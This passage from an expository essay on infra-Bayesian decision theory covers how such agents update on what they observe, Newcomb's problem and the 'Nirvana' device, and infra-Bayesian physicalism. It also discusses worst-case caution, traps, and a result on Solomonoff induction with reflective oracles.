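Ingrid's hypothesis contains every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever bets she plans, one of these ways would cost her 47.5 cents on average, so she refuses to bet and loses nothing.

### Remembering the branches that didn't happen

An agent that picks the best policy in advance should still want to follow it after it learns something. The usual update rule ensures this for a Bayesian agent, but Diffractor and Vanessa use an example with two possible worlds to show that the obvious version of the rule for sets does not.

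In both worlds, the agent sees a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY world, it gets 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
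| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to say "tails" every time. But once the coin shows heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen no longer has any reason to prefer "tails", because either reply earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other.

The remedy is to keep two things for each world. One is a measure m, which gives the possible futures their original probabilities without scaling them back up to 1. The other is a number b, the expected reward from the branches that didn't happen. The value of a policy is then

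min over (m, b) of m(U) + b.

An agent that would have said "tails" after tails has b = 0.5 in COPY and b = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now brings the total to 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" brings it to 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as it planned.

The measures must keep their original size because the observation can have a different probability in each world. If heads had a probability of 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in another, rescaling each measure separately to a total of 1 would erase that difference.

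This rule makes the agent's next action depend on what it would have done in branches that didn't happen. Suppose it had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails. Then b is 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent should say "heads". The history alone therefore doesn't determine the best action, whereas a Bayesian agent can ignore the branches that didn't happen.

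### Worlds that react to the policy

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box depend on what the agent would do, not only on what it has done so far. The worst-case rule alone works badly here. It makes the agent take both boxes, because that guarantees 1,000 dollars and taking only the closed box could bring nothing.

Diffractor and Vanessa replace the one world that reacts to the agent's policy with a set of worlds that don't react to it. Each world has a different prediction of the policy built in. If the agent ever acts against that prediction, it goes to *Nirvana*, where its reward is infinite.

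| Agent's choice | World that expects the closed box only | World that expects both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | 1,000,000 | infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The worst world for an agent is always one where the prediction is accurate, so the minimum comes from that world. The agent therefore takes only the closed box.

This looks artificial because we add infinite rewards only to make sure they never matter. We could instead cross out the mispredicted branches, and later mathematics does something close to that. If the agent minimises losses and probabilities may add up to less than 1, we can give those branches no probability. Missing probability adds no loss, so a world that mispredicts the agent looks good to the agent and is not the worst case. In a later comment on the introduction, Appel wrote that the trick had gone from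 a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from elegant mathematics.

The device fails if the agent can never expose a wrong prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box exactly when it expects that an agent who sees it full would take that box alone. In a world where the predictor expects the agent to take both, the second box is empty, so the agent never faces a full box and can't prove the prediction wrong. That world guarantees only 1,000 dollars whatever the agent would have done with a full box, so the agent gains nothing from being willing to leave the 1,000 dollars behind. If the predictor accidentally fills the box even once in a million times, the agent can expose a wrong prediction, and the device works again.

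The version with infinite reward also requires deterministic policies. To randomise, an agent must use a random number generator in its environment, and the hypotheses may include worlds where that generator is biased or where a predictor can read it. This is less convenient than giving the agent a private source of randomness, but a robot's random number chip is also part of the world.

In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a commenter asked why one couldn't combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory, which also recommends taking only the closed box. The reply was mainly that an updateless agent with a single prior still needs realizability, meaning that its prior must include the true world.

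### Which computations does the world run?

So far, the agent has been separate from its world, sending it actions and receiving observations. Kosoy and Appel remove this separation in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so an agent needs a *bridge rule* to predict its camera image from them. This rule translates physical states into observations and the agent's signals into physical effects.

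Bridge rules make hypotheses longer, and they also make some strange hypotheses relatively short. "Every pixel is black" is a short description of an observation, so the hypothesis that physics changes whenever every pixel turns black is only a little longer than ordinary physics. An agent that prefers short hypotheses therefore has to take seriously the possibility that covering its camera will change the laws of physics.

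A physicalist hypothesis instead contains joint beliefs about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. The agent may not know those outputs, because it can't run every program. A construction called the *bridge transform* uses these beliefs to determine which computations the universe might be running.

For example, suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. In one hypothesis, a screen shows the program's output. The output can't change without the screen changing too, so the physical state determines the output, and the program counts as running. In another hypothesis, there is only a rock, which is the same whichever output is correct. The rock doesn't determine the output, so the program may not be running.

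This requires the agent to be uncertain about the output. If it were certain that 2 + 2 is 4, it couldn't consider a different result, and every rock would count as calculating 2 + 2.

The agent locates itself in the universe by determining which inputs the universe runs the agent's program on. A memory counts as real only if the universe also runs that program on every earlier stage of the memory. When the agent evaluates a policy, it takes responsibility only for what it does after real memories. Otherwise it would also be responsible for copies of itself that someone had started with fake memories.

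The agent's values must concern computations too. A selfish agent's values concern its own program, while those of an agent that wants diamonds concern simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. Kosoy and Appel require these values to be *monotonic*, which means that running more computations can never make things worse. They require this because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but can never rule it out. If an agent disvalued some computation, its worst case would therefore always include every rock running that computation.

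For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room, the best universe contains both experiences and the worst contains neither. So destroying the universe is always the worst outcome. Most people can imagine lives worse than no life at all, so human values don't seem to fit the framework. When a reader asked how it could describe humans, Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know." She considers this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically strange.

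The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the theory to specify human judgment. The theory is also unfinished, since the paper assumes finite sets and a fixed time limit and doesn't yet prove that physicalist agents learn faster than those that need bridge rules.

### How cautious is too cautious?

An agent that prepares for the worst conceivable world would never cross a road. A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction imagined an agent learning to play slot machines while a meteor might crash through the ceiling. If the agent is completely uncertain about the meteor, it may spend its time saying goodbye, which has some value whether or not the meteor hits.

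In the full theory, however, the agent has a prior over *several* sets. It finds the worst case within each set and then averages these values:

V(π) = Σᵢ ζᵢ · min over μ in Hᵢ of E(U | μ, π),

where ζᵢ is the weight of set Hᵢ. Suppose the farmer gives 95% to an ordinary year with an even chance of rain, and 5% to the hypothesis that anything might happen. The worst case of the second hypothesis is 0 for either crop. Policy A is then worth 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 and policy B is worth 3.8, so she plants the thirsty crop. A hypothesis under which she is doomed whatever she does has no effect on her choice.

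This answers the general objection that the agent would be paralysed, but some of the caution remains. Suppose Ingrid also considers that Omega might pick questions by tossing a coin, which would make each bet worth 5 cents. She still refuses to bet unless she gives that hypothesis a weight above 0.475/0.525, or about 90%. If Omega does toss a coin, she passes up money until she has enough evidence. However, the worst-case value is only a lower bound, and an agent will usually do better if its environment isn't adversarial.

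The result also depends on which worlds are in the set. The farmer's choice changed when her lowest probability of a wet year passed 0.4, and the worst-case rule doesn't determine what that lowest probability should be. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) argues that one can infer a credal set from several samples of training data. For the farmer, these might be rainfall records from different decades. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but such a set can leave out a drought worse than any on record. A wider set protects against more surprises but gives a weaker guarantee. Kosoy and Appel's prior over sets makes the choice of any one set matter less, but somebody still has to choose the sets and their weights.

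Irreversible mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose one of two identical-looking wells is deadly, and an agent has no way to test them. Whichever well it tries first, it dies in one of the two possible worlds, so no policy can learn to do as well as someone who knew which well was safe. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers both such *traps* and *learnability*. A set of hypotheses is learnable if some policy eventually does nearly as well as possible under each of them. Theorems about learning then apply only to learnable sets, which leaves out many of the situations in which people most want a guarantee.

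The worst-case rule gives some protection against traps that the agent has thought of. The agent that used Thompson sampling eventually tried the well that might poison it. If an infra-Bayesian agent's set includes a world where that well is certainly poisonous, it keeps using the old well, which yields 0.6 a day. But if the new well is good, the agent never finds out and gives up 0.4 a day forever.

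Finally, no computer could find the worst case over a huge set of worlds, for every policy and over the whole future. One commenter listed this reliance on "global evaluation" among the theory's physical impossibilities. Part of the reply is that the hypotheses can be easy to compute. Checking whether every other bit of a sequence is 0 takes almost no computation, even though a complete model of the sequence may be impossible to compute. The theory is also meant as an ideal for practical algorithms to approximate. In a later review of the physicalist paper, Kosoy said she had spent most of the intervening year on performance guarantees for infra-Bayesian versions of *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

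A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that hard-to-compute hypotheses are such an obstacle. Suppose a learner knows that a function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general. But the learner can ask about a network of n points in which every point is connected to every other. The answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second, so the learner can identify the function with one question. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that anyone is very unlikely to be able to write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

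### Learning a rule that covers half the bits

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a single prior can handle partial knowledge if the predictor has a reflective oracle and only has to predict. Solomonoff induction is the predictive part of AIXI.

Suppose that every even-numbered bit of an endless sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that the probability it gave to the correct even bit did not converge to 1. A normalised version, whose probabilities always add up to 1, does learn every computable rule of this deterministic kind.

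Kusum's predictor, which we can call ξ, mixes all the sources that a machine with a given reflective oracle can produce. The proof compares ξ with a hypothesis ν that follows the rule on even bits and copies ξ's own forecasts on odd bits. A machine with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so ν is one of the sources in the mixture. For every finite sequence x, we therefore have

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−k) · ν(x),

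where k is roughly the length of ν's description. The two agree on every odd bit, so those bits cancel. On even bits, ν gives the correct value a probability of 1. The product of all the probabilities that ξ gives to the correct even bits therefore never falls below 2^(−k). If k is 20, for example, ξ can give a correct even bit a probability of 1/2 at most 20 times.

The main theorem covers rules that only limit probabilities. Suppose that after each history, a computable rule gives a lower and an upper bound for the probability that the next bit is 1. Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast at time t to the permitted interval. Then, for *every* process that obeys the bounds,

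2 · E(d₁² + d₂² + …) ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where K is the length of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant. The forecasts therefore approach the permitted intervals with probability 1, even if the rest of the process isn't computable. If K + C is 100 bits, the theorem implies that ξ misses the interval by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, over all time.

Kosoy had proved in 2017 that one can construct a forecaster that learns incomplete models of a more general kind. Kusum's models are narrower, but her result applies to a standard predictor and bounds its total error. The result weakens the argument that a single prior fails whenever the truth lies outside its hypotheses, but doesn't remove the problem of irreflexivity for real computers, because it relies on an oracle they don't have.

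The theorem also does not tell an agent what to do. Suppose the rule is that the chance of a wet year lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Forecasts of 0.35 and 0.65 both satisfy the theorem, but a farmer who maximises expected yield plants the hardy crop after the first and the thirsty crop after the second. A farmer who maximises worst-case expected yield plants the hardy crop either way, because the thirsty crop guarantees an expected yield of only 3.

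A gambler who trusts the forecasts can do even worse, as in the following example, which isn't Kusum's. Suppose each bit of a sequence is whichever value ξ considers less likely, and the gambler bets on the likelier value at Bob's odds. Kusum also proves that ξ's forecasts are *calibrated* on every sequence, which means roughly that among bits with forecasts near 70%, about 70% turn out to be 1. On this sequence, the forecasts can be calibrated only by approaching 1/2. Even at 1/2, the gambler expects to gain 5 cents a round, so she keeps betting and loses a dollar every time.

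If the sequence also recorded her bets, "every bet loses" would be a simple rule, and ξ would learn it. But the theorem, like the convergence result for embedded agents, covers only the sequence that occurs. A farmer who always plants the hardy crop may therefore never correct her forecasts for the thirsty one.
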